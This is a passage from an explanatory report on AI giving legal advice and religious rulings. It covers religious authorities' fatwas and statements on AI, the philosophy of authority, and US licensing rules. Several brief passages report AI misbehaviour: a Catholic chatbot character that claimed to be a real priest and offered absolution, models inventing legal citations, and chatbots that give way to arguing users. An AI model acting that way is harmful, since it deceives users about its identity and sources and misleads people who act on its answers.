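This evidence is thin, as Lou and Shin acknowledge. The models are small and old, and larger ones would probably cope better. Few people misspell every second word. But the test was too easy in another respect, because a tenant's irrelevant details are about her landlord and her heating, which makes them much harder to tell from the relevant ones than a description of a mountain. The experiment also never tested what happens when a decisive fact is missing, which is what went wrong for the tenant.

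Lou and Shin expect the gap between people with and without lawyers to grow as models improve, because better reasoning helps most when the question is complete. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions that had no answer. That fits with how rarely the leading models declined questions of Islamic law. But developers can also train models to notice when a fact is missing and ask for it, so the prediction could be wrong. Testing it would require comparing how several generations of models score on complete and incomplete versions of the same legal questions. Lou and Shin know of no study that has measured this across different areas of law.

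Lou and Shin treat fabricated legal authority as part of the same problem, since a model that lacks facts may invent them. In a 2024 study they cite, fabrications appeared in 58% of GPT-4's answers about federal court cases and 88% of Llama 2's, the lowest and highest rates reported. Those rates are out of date. Lou and Shin say that models have improved "by leaps and bounds", although invented citations still turn up in court filings. Fabrication is also less of a danger to the tenant than to a lawyer writing a brief, because the answer she files may be a form that needs no citations, but she must know which form to file and by when.

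The best record of what people type when they ask an AI comes from the Czech Republic. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analyses 3,847 queries that 1,252 users of the legal group Frank Bold sent to GPT-4, which used retrieval to answer them. About 70% of the queries contained no facts of the case. Of all queries, 65% asked for legal information, which often requires no such facts, but 35% asked for advice. Since only 30% of all queries included facts, at least one in seven requests for advice gave none to apply the law to, and the true share could be much higher. The study did not track what the users did next.

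### Testing a product on its users

An exam score can be evidence that a model knows medicine or law. It is useful for screening, since a model that gets the law wrong when given all the relevant facts is unlikely to help someone who leaves some out. But showing that a product helps tenants respond to eviction notices requires comparing tenants, or people like them, who use it with a similar group who don't. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test medical chatbots with real users before public release, and the same reasoning applies to legal chatbots.

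The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of users. The Oxford control group could use the National Health Service's website, which is free and written for patients. A chatbot that adds nothing to that website might still help people who have no such source or can't read the one they have. So a result from one group of users may not hold for another, even with the same product.

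A legal version of the trial would not be difficult to design. A court could give volunteers a mock summons and a page of facts, most of them irrelevant. Half would use the chatbot, and half would use a search engine and the court's website. The court would count how many in each group named the right form and date. The mock court experiment shows that researchers can recruit lay people for this kind of exercise and have judges assess the results.

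The usual objection, that models change faster than anyone can run trials, applies much less to a developer testing a product than to academic publishing. The Oxford team gathered its data in eight weeks and paid the participants in its final sample about £2,900 in total, but the results it had collected by October 2024 were not published until February 2026. Experts also need time to write the cases and agree on the correct answers, but a developer can reuse both when the next model arrives.

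## What do religious authorities allow AI to do?

Religious authorities mostly let scholars use AI for research and let believers use it to learn. Those that have ruled on whether believers may rely on an AI answer as a religious ruling have said they may not. Nearly all the explicit rulings come from Muslim bodies, several of which have offices that answer believers' questions every day. Fatwas are non-binding, including those about AI, so they guide believers' consciences but don't take products off the market. Authorities have more control over the AI services they run themselves.

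### Egypt's rulings

Someone who often consulted AI applications about Islamic law asked Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta whether this was permissible. The Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, answered on 22 September 2025 in fatwa 8784. The English version, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, concludes that relying on AI for a fatwa is "impermissible in Islamic law".

The same fatwa accepts AI in general, as long as it is used for a lawful purpose. The ruling rests on two principles: Islamic law tolerates whatever scripture leaves unmentioned, and a tool takes on the legal status of the purpose it serves.

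Dar al-Ifta excludes fatwas partly because of the quality of AI's answers. It says experience has shown that these answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, whereas a fatwa should clear up uncertainty. It adds that AI applications follow no sound method for deriving rulings, don't distinguish authoritative sources from others, and cannot assess their starting information or their conclusions.

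Another reason is that some rulings depend on custom and change with it. The fatwa cites the medieval jurist al-Qarafi, who called it ignorance to keep applying such a ruling after the custom has changed. For example, the legal effect of a husband's words can depend on how people around him use them.

The remaining reasons concern the mufti as a person. A mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim who is honest, of sound mind, and well behaved in public and private. Dar al-Ifta quotes the jurist al-Nawawi, who described the mufti as an heir of the prophets and, in effect, a signatory to God's words.

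A better model might resolve the complaints about quality. The fatwa seems to allow for this, since it says that "no current applications" match a qualified mufti's flexibility. But no technical improvement would satisfy the requirement to be a legally accountable Muslim. Dar al-Ifta does not say whether that requirement alone would exclude AI.

The fatwa also does not define what counts as relying on AI. In a later article, *Resolving Family Issues*, Ayyad writes that parents should teach teenagers that asking AI a religious question is "not necessarily wrong". Ayyad says people may use it to find sources, learn basic concepts, explore scholars' differing opinions and work out what to ask a scholar, but should then take any serious personal, family or religious matter to a qualified human. This advice is looser than fatwa 8784, which makes no exception for minor questions such as whether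 eye drops break a fast.

Ayyad is most concerned about marriage. A person who reads that a divorce has taken effect may act on it immediately. A question that looks purely legal may also stem from years of disagreement or money trouble, and the couple may need mediation before anyone applies a ruling. He argues that AI does not bear a mufti's religious accountability for the consequences, and that it responds to the words in a prompt, while a scholar has to understand the person asking.

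In January 2026 Dar al-Ifta added a ruling that forbids relying "independently or entirely" on AI to interpret the Quran, according to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). Its stated reason is that AI may attribute a false meaning to scripture from sources nobody can verify. The wording appears to allow readers to use AI if they check its explanation against a recognised commentary. Ayyad advises consulting established commentaries, trusted scholars or accredited institutions, as Ata reports in *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*.

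Egyptian officials have been more willing to use AI inside a fatwa office. In January 2020, Egypt announced a project to develop an AI-enhanced fatwa system, according to Pimentel in *Chat GPMufti*. In August 2025, less than six weeks before fatwa 8784, Ayyad discussed AI support for fatwa work with the head of the United Arab Emirates' Islamic affairs authority. TechNave's *UAE and Egypt explore AI to modernise fatwa delivery* reports that the officials wanted AI to assist with research and analysis under human oversight.

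### Rules for muftis

Fatwa 8784 covers what believers may do. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (al-Sharif, 2026) sets out rules for muftis. It is on the website of Jordan's General Iftaa` Department, but it is one researcher's work and not a formal ruling.

Al-Sharif would let muftis use AI to collect jurists' opinions, index the evidence, identify what scholars disagree about in a recurring case, and archive earlier fatwas. Al-Sharif would not let them delegate a fatwa to a machine or pass on a ruling they don't understand. They would have to review everything the system produces and follow their institution's legal method. When a major new problem arises, they should use AI only to understand the facts. They should also tell the person asking that a human reached the ruling and used AI only as a tool.

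This limits AI to helping the expert search. A mufti dealing with the husband who divorced his wife in anger could have AI gather what each school says about degrees of anger, but would still have to question the husband. Al-Sharif excludes software from issuing fatwas because a mufti must weigh the person's circumstances and the ruling's effects, and must be able to bear responsibility for the ruling.

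Iran's clerics have also welcomed AI as an aid. The Qom Seminary, the world's largest Shia institution, partners with the city's leading AI research centre, and Pimentel reports that religious leaders there call AI one more tool for scholars.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is broader and much less specific. The Academy is a council of jurists within the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim-majority states, and it adopted the resolution at a meeting in Doha in May 2025. It holds that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

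- The purpose, use, funding and outcomes are lawful.
- The AI brings benefit and prevents harm.
- It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
- It protects information, rights and freedoms.
- It does not threaten individuals, society or national security.
- Its use is honest, properly documented and transparent.

The resolution does not mention fatwas, so it neither approves nor forbids fatwa chatbots. A chatbot that invents sayings of the Prophet would presumably fail the last condition, but the Academy didn't say so. It also recommended a study of whether AI should have legal personality.

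### Indonesia

Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, ruled at its national assembly of scholars in 2023 that Muslims may ask AI religious questions but may not follow the answers as guidance, according to the news agency Antara. Someone could therefore ask a chatbot whether eye drops break a fast, but would have to check with a scholar before relying on the answer.

Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, who chaired the committee responsible, gave two reasons. He said that AI may come to surpass human knowledge, but that nobody can yet guarantee its answers are true. He also said that non-Muslims still produce the technology, which biases the answers. The organisation's leadership recommended that its own scholars and members build an AI with content from people authorised to issue fatwas.

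Other Indonesian authorities issued warnings in July 2026. Republika's *Kemenag* (2026) reports that the religious affairs ministry considers AI preachers popular with young people but unable to replace scholars. Muchlis Hanafi, a director at the ministry, said that Islamic learning also involves context, method and wisdom in applying the texts. Questions that need a legal ruling must therefore go to scholars and religious institutions, according to Layli's *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (2026). Later that month, the Indonesian Ulema Council declared a "digital jihad" to warn people about learning religion from AI without a teacher. *MUI Canangkan Jihad Digital* (2026) reports that the council stressed *sanad*, the chain of teachers through which religious knowledge passes.

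Muhammadiyah, the country's other very large Muslim organisation, has built something close to what its rival recommended. In November 2026 it released a public chatbot called ChatHPT, named after the *Himpunan Putusan Tarjih*, its collected religious rulings. *Strategic technological innovation through ChatMu* (Adhantoro, Gunawan and colleagues, 2025) studies an information app that Muhammadiyah already had. ChatHPT answers questions about Islam by referring to the organisation's official documents (Sumiyati, *Gak Kalah Canggih! Muhammadiyah Rilis ChatHPT*, 2026), but its answers may not be treated as official fatwas (Berita Harian, *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah*, 2026).

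### Who checks the official services

Singapore's Islamic Religious Council uses AI internally for fatwa research. Its IftaSG system is a language model that the council has adapted with tailored instructions and curated datasets. Scholars keep oversight of final rulings, according to *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026), a parliamentary reply from the country's culture ministry, MCCY. A member of parliament had also asked whether the council would develop its own AI platform for religious information. The reply announced no such plan and directed people to the council's existing MuslimSG service, and to qualified religious teachers for complex matters.

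In Saudi Arabia, the Manara robot at the Grand Mosque in Mecca answers the public's religious questions in several languages and connects people to senior clerics by live video when a question is complex, according to iAfrica's *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT*. If the robot only repeats approved fatwas, scholars have reviewed all of its answers in advance, but if it composes its own, they see only the questions that reach the video link.

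Dubai tried a narrower service, Virtual Ifta, which could answer only simple questions about prayer, in Arabic and English, when it opened in October 2019. CSIS's *Cyber-Sheikh* gives the example of whether a worshipper may fight off someone trying to ruin the prayer. Some scholars objected that a computer would never understand the person asking, and others that the chatbot came from the government instead of a religious organisation. Pimentel reports that Dubai planned to add other topics, but closed the service within two years as it turned to business uses of AI.

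| Service | What qualified people check | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| IftaSG (Singapore) | The final ruling | Search aid for the expert |
| Virtual Ifta (Dubai, closed) | Probably the stored answers, in advance | Approved answer bank |
| Manara robot (Mecca) | Complex questions, by video, and perhaps the stored answers | Approved answer bank or free answers, with escalation |
| ChatHPT (Indonesia) | The official documents it refers to | Between an approved answer bank and unsupervised advice |

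ChatHPT is hard to place because Muhammadiyah's scholars have approved its documents but not necessarily its answers. If the chatbot writes its own replies, the scholars haven't vetted the wording or whether the document fits the question. Warning users that the answers are not fatwas clarifies their status but doesn't catch errors. If the scholars regularly read a sample of the replies, the service would come closer to the role of free answers with sampled audit.

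### The Catholic Church

The Catholic Church has no close equivalent of the fatwa. A Catholic who doubts whether a marriage is valid takes the case to a church tribunal. The Vatican's statements on AI deal mainly with how humans differ from machines, and its firmest limits concern preaching and the sacraments.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note published by two Vatican departments in January 2025, says that AI should complement human intelligence, not replace it. According to an opinion piece in the National Catholic Reporter, the note's central distinction is that AI can simulate reasoning and generate language but has no conscience, freedom or moral responsibility. Pope Leo XIV made a similar point about preaching early in 2026, when he told clergy that to give a homily is to share faith, which AI "will never be able to" do, according to Futurism's *Artificial Indulgence* (2026). Unlike Dar al-Ifta's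 remark, which was about current applications, the Pope's also applies to future software.

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo writes that no computer system can create "a conscience that discerns good from evil" (quoted in Spirituality & Practice's *Magnifica Humanitas*). But he also writes that artificial imitations of advice, empathy and friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful". Catholic AI developers have repeatedly pointed to the paragraph containing that remark, according to New Polity's *On the Papal Endorsement of Chatbots*.

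Canon law allows only a priest to hear confession, as the theologian Thomas Rausch explained when an "AI Jesus" installation attracted attention. Loyola Marymount University's *Confession to a Computer?* quotes him as saying the installation had "nothing to do with a sacramental encounter".

In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends the Catholic faith, launched Father Justin, an AI character dressed as a priest. Users reported that the character claimed to be a real priest and offered them absolution. Within days, Catholic Answers replaced him with a lay character called Justin.

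Magisterium AI, a better-known Catholic chatbot, belongs to Longbeard, a private company. Its scholarly advisory board includes Michael Baggot, a priest and bioethicist who was a guest on the On Point episode *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*. An advisory board can guide a product without reading its answers, so having one does not show that anyone reviews them.

A trusted source can also be out of date. In 2024, Magisterium AI, then still in beta, said that a priest could not bless people in a same-sex relationship. Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* noted that this answer overlooked recent guidance. The Vatican had authorised such blessings, outside formal rites, in December 2023.

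Longbeard's chief executive, Matthew Harvey Sanders, argued in an interview that banning AI would drive Catholics to tools that "no one in the Church can see or shape". He also said that whoever owns an AI system decides what it says, a worry he shares with Nahdlatul Ulama. The interview, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026), appeared in Crux, a news outlet that Longbeard sponsors.

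Sanders wants the Vatican to help create a test of how faithfully models represent Church teaching. Shiner reports that in May 2026 Pope Leo approved a commission that brings together seven Vatican departments and will draft policy on the use of AI. The commission could take up Sanders's proposal.

### Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism

No central office decides Jewish law for all Jews, so positions on AI come from individual rabbis and separate movements. In 2019 the Conservative movement's law committee approved a responsum by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines. It addresses whether people are liable for work a machine does for them on the Sabbath, and whether a robot could perform a religious commandment. Neither question covers whether a chatbot's ruling counts, which a person who consults one needs to know.

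Older rabbinic texts discuss people who rule from texts they have not mastered. The Talmud condemns those who memorise the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, and rule straight from it without knowing the reasons. In the twelfth century, the Spanish rabbi Joseph ibn Migash defended one version of this practice. He preferred people who relied on earlier authorities' written rulings (responsa) without understanding the Talmud to people who wrongly thought they could derive the law from the Talmud directly. Ibn Migash was writing about people, but applied to software, his view would favour a bank of approved answers over a model that reasons from scripture.

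Buddhist and Hindu authorities do not appear to have issued comparable rulings. Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, introduced an android called Mindar in 2019 to preach on the Heart Sutra, a short Buddhist scripture. But Mindar delivers a fixed sermon and doesn't advise individuals.

### Where the positions agree and differ

These authorities do not reject AI altogether, but none recognises an AI system as qualified to issue a religious ruling. They differ on how much a believer may rely on AI without consulting a scholar.

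The husband who divorced his wife in anger would get different instructions in different places. Nahdlatul Ulama would let him ask a chatbot whether he is still married, but not act on its answer. Egypt's fatwa also forbids him to rely on a chatbot's answer, although Ayyad would let him use AI to learn the terms and prepare to meet a mufti. In Jordan he must see a mufti in person, and al-Sharif would have the mufti disclose any use of AI. ChatHPT could answer him from Muhammadiyah's documents, but the answer would carry a warning that it is not an official fatwa, which leaves unclear whether he may act on it.

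The authorities also differ on whether AI may answer simple questions. Dubai was willing to automate answers about prayer, and Ayyad's article requires a scholar only for serious matters. Fatwa 8784 and Nahdlatul Ulama's ruling contain no exception for simple questions.

More accurate models could narrow some of these differences. Hidayatullah objects mainly because nobody can yet guarantee the answers, and much of Dar al-Ifta's case is about the failings of current systems. Accuracy would not satisfy al-Sharif, who requires someone who can bear responsibility for the ruling, or change Pope Leo's view that a machine cannot share faith.

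## Does a religious ruling need a human author even when the answer is correct?

A religious ruling probably doesn't need a human author when the question is routine and the answer is settled. Muslim jurists have long let believers act on rulings that someone merely passes on, so an answer can be fit to follow even if whoever delivers it could not have issued it. But a qualified person must have made the ruling originally, and someone must establish that it fits the case.

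"Correct" is a difficult word where schools disagree. Here it means the answer that a qualified scholar of the asker's own school would give after learning all the relevant facts. If a chatbot gives exactly that answer to the husband who divorced his wife in anger, any remaining objection must be about who or what gave it. The strongest such objection has five steps:

1. A ruling is an act by a person who answers for it, as well as a piece of content.
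2. The act requires learning, integrity and knowledge of the asker's circumstances.
3. An AI system lacks at least one of these.
4. So its output is not a ruling.
5. So a believer may not act on it.

### A ruling as something a person does

The first premise has good support in both Islam and Judaism. An article on the Islamic website Alukah describes the mufti as giving a fatwa "as if he is the vicegerent of Allah". The medieval jurist Ibn Hamdan held that an unqualified person who issues a fatwa without dire need commits a sin, according to *The Ruling of Fatwa from Ineligible Individual*, published by the Malaysian mufti's office Pejabat Mufti Wilayah Persekutuan. Mosaic's *Can Artificial Intelligence Render Decisions of Jewish Law?* (2023) reports that Rabbi Isaac of Corbeil, in thirteenth-century France, considered ruling a commandment for anyone able to do it when nobody more capable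 is available. Software can neither sin nor obey a commandment, so on this view it cannot do what a mufti or a rabbi does.

The same words can be a ruling on one occasion and not on another. A legal passage quoted in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate* uses *hora'ah*, the Hebrew term for a ruling, only for a decision about an actual case. A student asked in the abstract which authority the law follows may give an opinion, because the answer does not decide anyone's case.

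The Israeli rabbi Michael Avraham argues in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)* that a religious ruling does not need a human author. He says that today's rabbis have no formal authority to rule, unlike the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism. People rely on them because they are experts and therefore probably right. People could rely on a machine for the same reason, and Avraham suggests testing it with the rabbinic ordination exams or having rabbis grade its answers. Rabbi Menashe Klein is said to have held that it is better to have a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake than by a computer that did not, a view Avraham calls absurd.

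Few rabbis seem to go as far as Avraham. Yuval Cherlow, a rabbi with the Israeli organisation Tzohar, writes in Tzohar's *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings* that a ruling may have an "institutional" element, so that only a qualified rabbi can make one. He believes the whole rabbinic world now takes this position. But he also points out that a model draws on qualified rabbis' rulings, and he finds it hard to say why the model's answers should count for less.

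Catholic confession has a much stronger requirement, since only a priest with the Church's permission can give absolution. The same words have no effect from anyone else, however wise, because absolution is supposed to change the penitent's standing before God. Ordinary spiritual advice only has to be good, so it doesn't have to come from a priest. Catherine of Siena, a fourteenth-century laywoman, advised a pope, though she could not have absolved him.

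A fatwa on whether a husband has divorced his wife is closer to advice than to a judge's decree. The husband's words either ended the marriage or didn't, and the mufti tells him which. A judge's decree can itself dissolve a marriage, which no chatbot could do, however well it knew the law. But knowing the law might be enough to tell the husband whether he is still married.

### What an AI system lacks

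If we assume a system gives the correct answer, we also assume it has enough learning for that question. The system may still lack integrity, knowledge of the circumstances, or anyone to answer for the ruling.

Rabbi Chaim Hillel Raskin, in *AI Paskening Halacha*, lists three things a rabbi must know: the legal sources, the details of the question, and how to apply the law to this person's situation, including how observant the person is. Raskin accepts that AI can help collect information, but doubts that it can assess the person asking.

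A system that questions the user would meet much of this requirement. It could ask the husband for the facts he left out, refuse to answer until he gave them, and ask to hear from his wife. It would still struggle to notice that he was hiding something, but so would a rabbi who answers by text message or a mufti who answers by email. The need to know the circumstances is therefore more a reason to prefer meetings in person over remote advice than to prefer humans over machines. Jordan's fatwa office applies the requirement consistently, refusing to handle these divorces remotely even when a mufti would answer.

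Integrity is harder for AI to supply. Meerangani, Rosele and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence in the Realm of Fatwa* that AI has neither *niyyah* (intention) nor *taqwa* (consciousness of God). How much this matters depends on why a mufti needs integrity. If the purpose is to stop a mufti from distorting rulings for money or favour, a correct answer has by definition not been distorted. Later answers may be, because chatbots can give way to users who argue and companies can alter the chatbots. If a ruling must also be an act of devotion, no machine could make one, even if its answer were correct.

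Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* considers the even harder-to-test argument that a rabbi needs God's help to reach the right conclusion, and that God would not help an AI, even one with perfect recall of all rabbinic literature. But if divine help makes rabbis more accurate, an AI that has reached the correct answer evidently did so without it. If the help doesn't affect accuracy, it is unclear what the person asking has lost.

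An institution could supply some of the accountability. Rabbi Daniel Nevins concludes in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI may help people make momentous decisions but that a human must remain responsible for them. A fatwa office could take responsibility for a system by testing it, publishing its answers under the office's name and correcting its mistakes. Such testing has a precedent. Pejabat Mufti Wilayah Persekutuan recounts that the early jurist Malik said he gave no fatwas until seventy scholars had testified that he was qualified.

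If nobody at the office read the husband's question, though, the office could not honestly claim to have judged his case. It would be taking responsibility for the system as a publisher does for a reference book. That seems enough for the question about eye drops, where everyone with the same two facts should get the same answer, but it is not enough for the divorce, where most of the judgement goes into finding out what happened. So premise 3 is true of a chatbot with no religious institution behind it, but when a fatwa office runs the system, whether the premise is true depends on the question.

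### Issuing a ruling and relaying one

Even if the argument succeeds as far as step 4, and an AI system's output is not a ruling, it does not follow that a believer is forbidden to act on that output.

The fifteenth-century Egyptian jurist Ibn al-Humam wrote that only a scholar capable of ijtihad is truly a mufti, and that anyone else who answers questions should report what such a scholar held. He concluded that the fatwas of his own time were not really fatwas but reports of a real mufti's words, passed on so that the questioner could act on them (translated by Brooks in *Some Protocols of Fatwa in Light of Classical Scholarship*). According to Tsourlaki (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence on Sunni Islam's Fatwa Issuance in Dubai and Egypt*, the ability to perform ijtihad had ceased to be an important condition for muftis by the mid-thirteenth century. By Ibn al-Humam's standard, then,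 Muslims have for centuries acted on answers that are not rulings, with their scholars' approval.

A defender of the argument can reply that the people who relayed those answers were at least pious and responsible. Questions on Islam's *Is it permissible to ask religious questions to artificial intelligence?* likewise argues that a fatwa requires knowledge, piety and responsibility.

Muftis may answer from books, even though a book is neither pious nor responsible. ‘Uthmānī (2020) gives the classical explanation in *The Principles of Iftā and its Etiquettes*. Someone who relays a jurist's view needs either a chain of transmission going back to that jurist or a famous book in general use. So many people have handed down a famous book that its contents are as well attested as the most widely transmitted reports. The book only has to preserve the jurist's view, because the authority belongs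 to the jurist.

An approved answer bank can meet that condition, because each stored answer is some mufti's view. Dubai's Virtual Ifta worked this way, according to Tsourlaki, replying with previously issued fatwas from its database. A chatbot that composes its own answers may not meet it, since it may produce a view that no jurist has ever held. Ahmad Kutty (2025), in *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?*, also stresses the chain of transmission. He allows people to use information from AI if they can verify its integrity, but not as a substitute for a reliable authority. A believer who traces a chatbot's answer to a genuine ruling is relying on the scholar who made it.

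Tracing an answer to its sources is difficult. Ibn Hajar al-Haytami, a sixteenth-century jurist, ruled that someone who had studied law from books without a teacher may not give fatwas. He added that even a person with proper teachers may not rule from one or two books, or from ten, because ten or twenty books may all rely on the same weak view.

The nineteenth-century jurist Ibn Abidin found single mistakes that later authors had copied into nearly twenty books. In one case described by ‘Uthmānī, the founders of the Hanafi school forbade payment for acts of worship. Later jurists made an exception for teaching the Quran, fearing that instruction would otherwise decline. Then Abu Bakr al-Haddad, who died around 1398, recorded that people could also be paid to recite it. Others repeated this, and some extended it to every form of worship.

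A language model would probably repeat such a mistake because respected books contain it, and a retrieval system could support it with twenty genuine citations. Human experts can also be misled this way. When Ibn Abidin issued a fatwa that contradicted a well-known manual, a group of muftis rejected it because they trusted the manual.

Whoever relays a ruling must also recognise conditions that the author left unstated and decide whether the ruling covers the case. ‘Uthmānī calls the second task a form of ijtihad that will be needed until the Day of Resurrection. In Virtual Ifta, the user did much of that task. As the user typed, the service displayed stored questions with similar wording, and the user picked the closest. That is reasonable for a question about eye drops, but an angry husband could easily pick a question that doesn't match what happened.

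A believer should therefore act on an AI answer only if it rests on a qualified scholar's ruling and there is good reason to think that the ruling fits the facts. Many answers to simple questions could meet both conditions, but few answers about a disputed divorce would.

### The oven of Akhnai

A story in the Talmud (Bava Metzia 59b), available in English as Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*, challenges the view that a ruling only needs to be correct. The rabbis are debating whether an oven made of separate segments, with sand between them, can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says it cannot, and the majority disagree. After failing to persuade them, he calls on a carob tree, a stream and the walls of the study hall to prove him right. The tree moves, the stream runs backwards and the walls lean, but his colleagues do not accept any of this as legal proof.

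Finally a voice from heaven declares that the law agrees with Rabbi Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua stands up and quotes Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." A later rabbi explains that God gave the Torah at Sinai, including its instruction that the rabbis follow the majority. God is said to have smiled and replied, "My children have triumphed over Me."

An accurate machine would be in much the same position as the voice. It might give the right answer to a disputed question, but the people entitled to decide could still decide otherwise, and their decision would be the law. The story also gives a reason for this arrangement. After the rabbis ostracise Rabbi Eliezer, their leader, Rabban Gamaliel, tells God that he acted so that disputes would not multiply in Israel. If anyone with a better source can overrule the majority, a community may never settle its disputes.

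The story supports the demand for a human author less than it seems to. Rabbi Eliezer was human, learned and, according to heaven, right, but he still lost because he lacked a majority. The story is also about how scholars make law, while most people who consult a rabbi or a chatbot want to know what the law already is. Once the rabbis had voted, anyone could have accurately told the oven's owner that it was impure. So the story is a strong argument against letting a machine settle a new or disputed question, but not against letting it report a decision that qualified people have made.

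The Talmud is not entirely consistent about heavenly voices. In another passage (Eruvin 13b), a heavenly voice sides with the school of Hillel over the school of Shammai. Medieval commentators reconciled the two passages partly by noting that Hillel's school already had the majority.

### Authority, understanding and trust

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that the normal way to justify one person's authority over another is to show that the second person will act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by using their own judgement. A believer who wants to fast properly already has a reason to find out whether eye drops break the fast. If a machine is right about this more often than the believer would be, Raz's test favours following it. The test is easy to pass, though, because it compares the machine's judgement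 with the believer's and not with the nearest mufti's.

In "Authority, Law and Morality" (1985), Raz also held that a directive can be binding only if it is, or is presented as, someone's view of how people should behave. A stored fatwa clearly meets this condition, but a newly generated answer probably isn't anyone's view, a problem that the rules for relaying a fatwa also expose.

Stephen Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Someone who would save more by obeying a financial planner has a good reason to obey, but this does not give the planner a right to command them. The objection is serious for a theory of government. It matters less for fatwas because they are non-binding, so a chatbot can be worth listening to without having a right to command the husband.

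Alison Hills raises a different problem in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). She describes Eleanor, who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she does not understand why, so she could not explain it or answer a similar question herself. Hills thinks that acting well requires this understanding. On her view, a more accurate machine could make the problem worse by giving people less reason to think for themselves.

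But anyone who simply obeys a mufti loses the same understanding, and a chatbot can explain its reasoning for as long as the user likes. The loss may also be smaller for rules of ritual, where many believers see obedience as valuable in itself. Hills's argument is a good reason to want rulings explained, but it gives little reason to insist that a human issue them.

Annette Baier's "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) comes closest to explaining what a machine cannot offer. Baier distinguished trusting people, which means depending on their goodwill, from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but he would not have betrayed them if he had slept in. The husband can rely on an accurate chatbot in the same way, but it has no goodwill towards him or his wife.

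Cherlow says that people who bring a question to a rabbi also come "to seek God", and he thinks that knowing a person wrote the answer adds something, even if a machine could have produced the same text. Avraham replies that people who want this should go to a rabbi, and that their wish is no reason to forbid everyone else from using a machine. He seems right about what should be allowed, but some people, like the couples Ayyad worries about, may not know that they need more than an answer.

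Relying on an AI system for religious rulings involves trusting the people who build and run it, and they can betray its users. For example, a company might quietly adjust a chatbot's rulings to please a government, and a user who thought of the chatbot as a neutral reference work would have no reason to suspect it.

### Who controls which rulings people see

Those operators can influence religious practice without issuing a ruling. In Middle East Forum's *Who Controls the Fatwa in the AI Age?*, Mohammad Taha Ali calls this "infrastructure authority", the power to shape religious conduct by managing people's access to religious knowledge. His essay is an argument and does not measure how much influence companies have, but he identifies a real change. Middle Eastern governments already regulate clerics, mosques and fatwa offices, while a chatbot's owner may be in another country and claim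 no religious authority.

Authorities controlled which rulings people heard long before AI. In the fourteenth century, they imprisoned Ibn Taymiyya for ruling that three pronouncements of divorce on one occasion count as one. He refused to retract, saying "I cannot conceal knowledge", as Tsourlaki recounts. Jordan's Board of Iftaa` now agrees with him, while the Hanafi service in Birmingham does not. Each answer is correct for the people who follow that authority. A developer who puts only one of them in a chatbot's library decides what thousands of couples will hear about their marriages, and an accuracy test written from the same library would not reveal that choice.

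Requiring human authors would leave more of this power with whoever appoints the muftis, which in many countries is the state. Official bodies also have their own interest in running religious AI. Al-Azhar's fatwa centre in Cairo announced an AI system less than three months after Dubai's opened, and Tsourlaki sees competition over religious authority in both projects. The scholars' arguments may still be right, but that interest is a reason to judge a service by what it discloses as well as by who runs it. If an answer names the scholar, the school and the main opposing view, the husband can at least see that another authority would have ruled differently on his marriage.

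## What may AI do for a person who has no lawyer?

In the United States, software may give anyone general legal information, but the law is unsettled on whether it may advise a person on their own case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the first lawsuit to accuse the maker of a general-purpose chatbot of practising law without a licence, was still pending in October 2026. Meanwhile, Colorado has announced which legal tools it will ordinarily not take action against, England licenses law firms that work through AI, and some American legislators want to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

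### How licensing rules reach software

Americans may represent themselves in court, so the rules on unauthorised practice of law restrict the people who help them. Each state writes its own rules, and most treat a breach as both a crime and a civil offence. Definitions of legal practice tend to be very broad. Illinois courts include "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law, which could cover a neighbour who explains a summons.

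A program cannot hold a licence or pay a fine, so the rules have to apply to the people responsible for it. Colorado's rules explicitly define unauthorised practice to include owning or controlling a website, app or bot that interactively provides services "involving the exercise of legal judgment".

Courts faced simpler versions of the problem long before chatbots. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of instructions and forms, because publishing a book for the general public is not advising a particular person. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in forms from their answers. Within months an appeals court lifted the ban, after the state legislature exempted such software provided it carried a clear statement that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

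A chatbot is harder to classify than a book or a form-filler. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for regulators, illustrates the difficulty with an exercise. A consumer uploads an eviction notice. One tool identifies the document, another adds a step-by-step guide to the eviction process, and a third recommends how this consumer should respond. Regulators must decide which of these tools their rules allow now and which they ought to allow.

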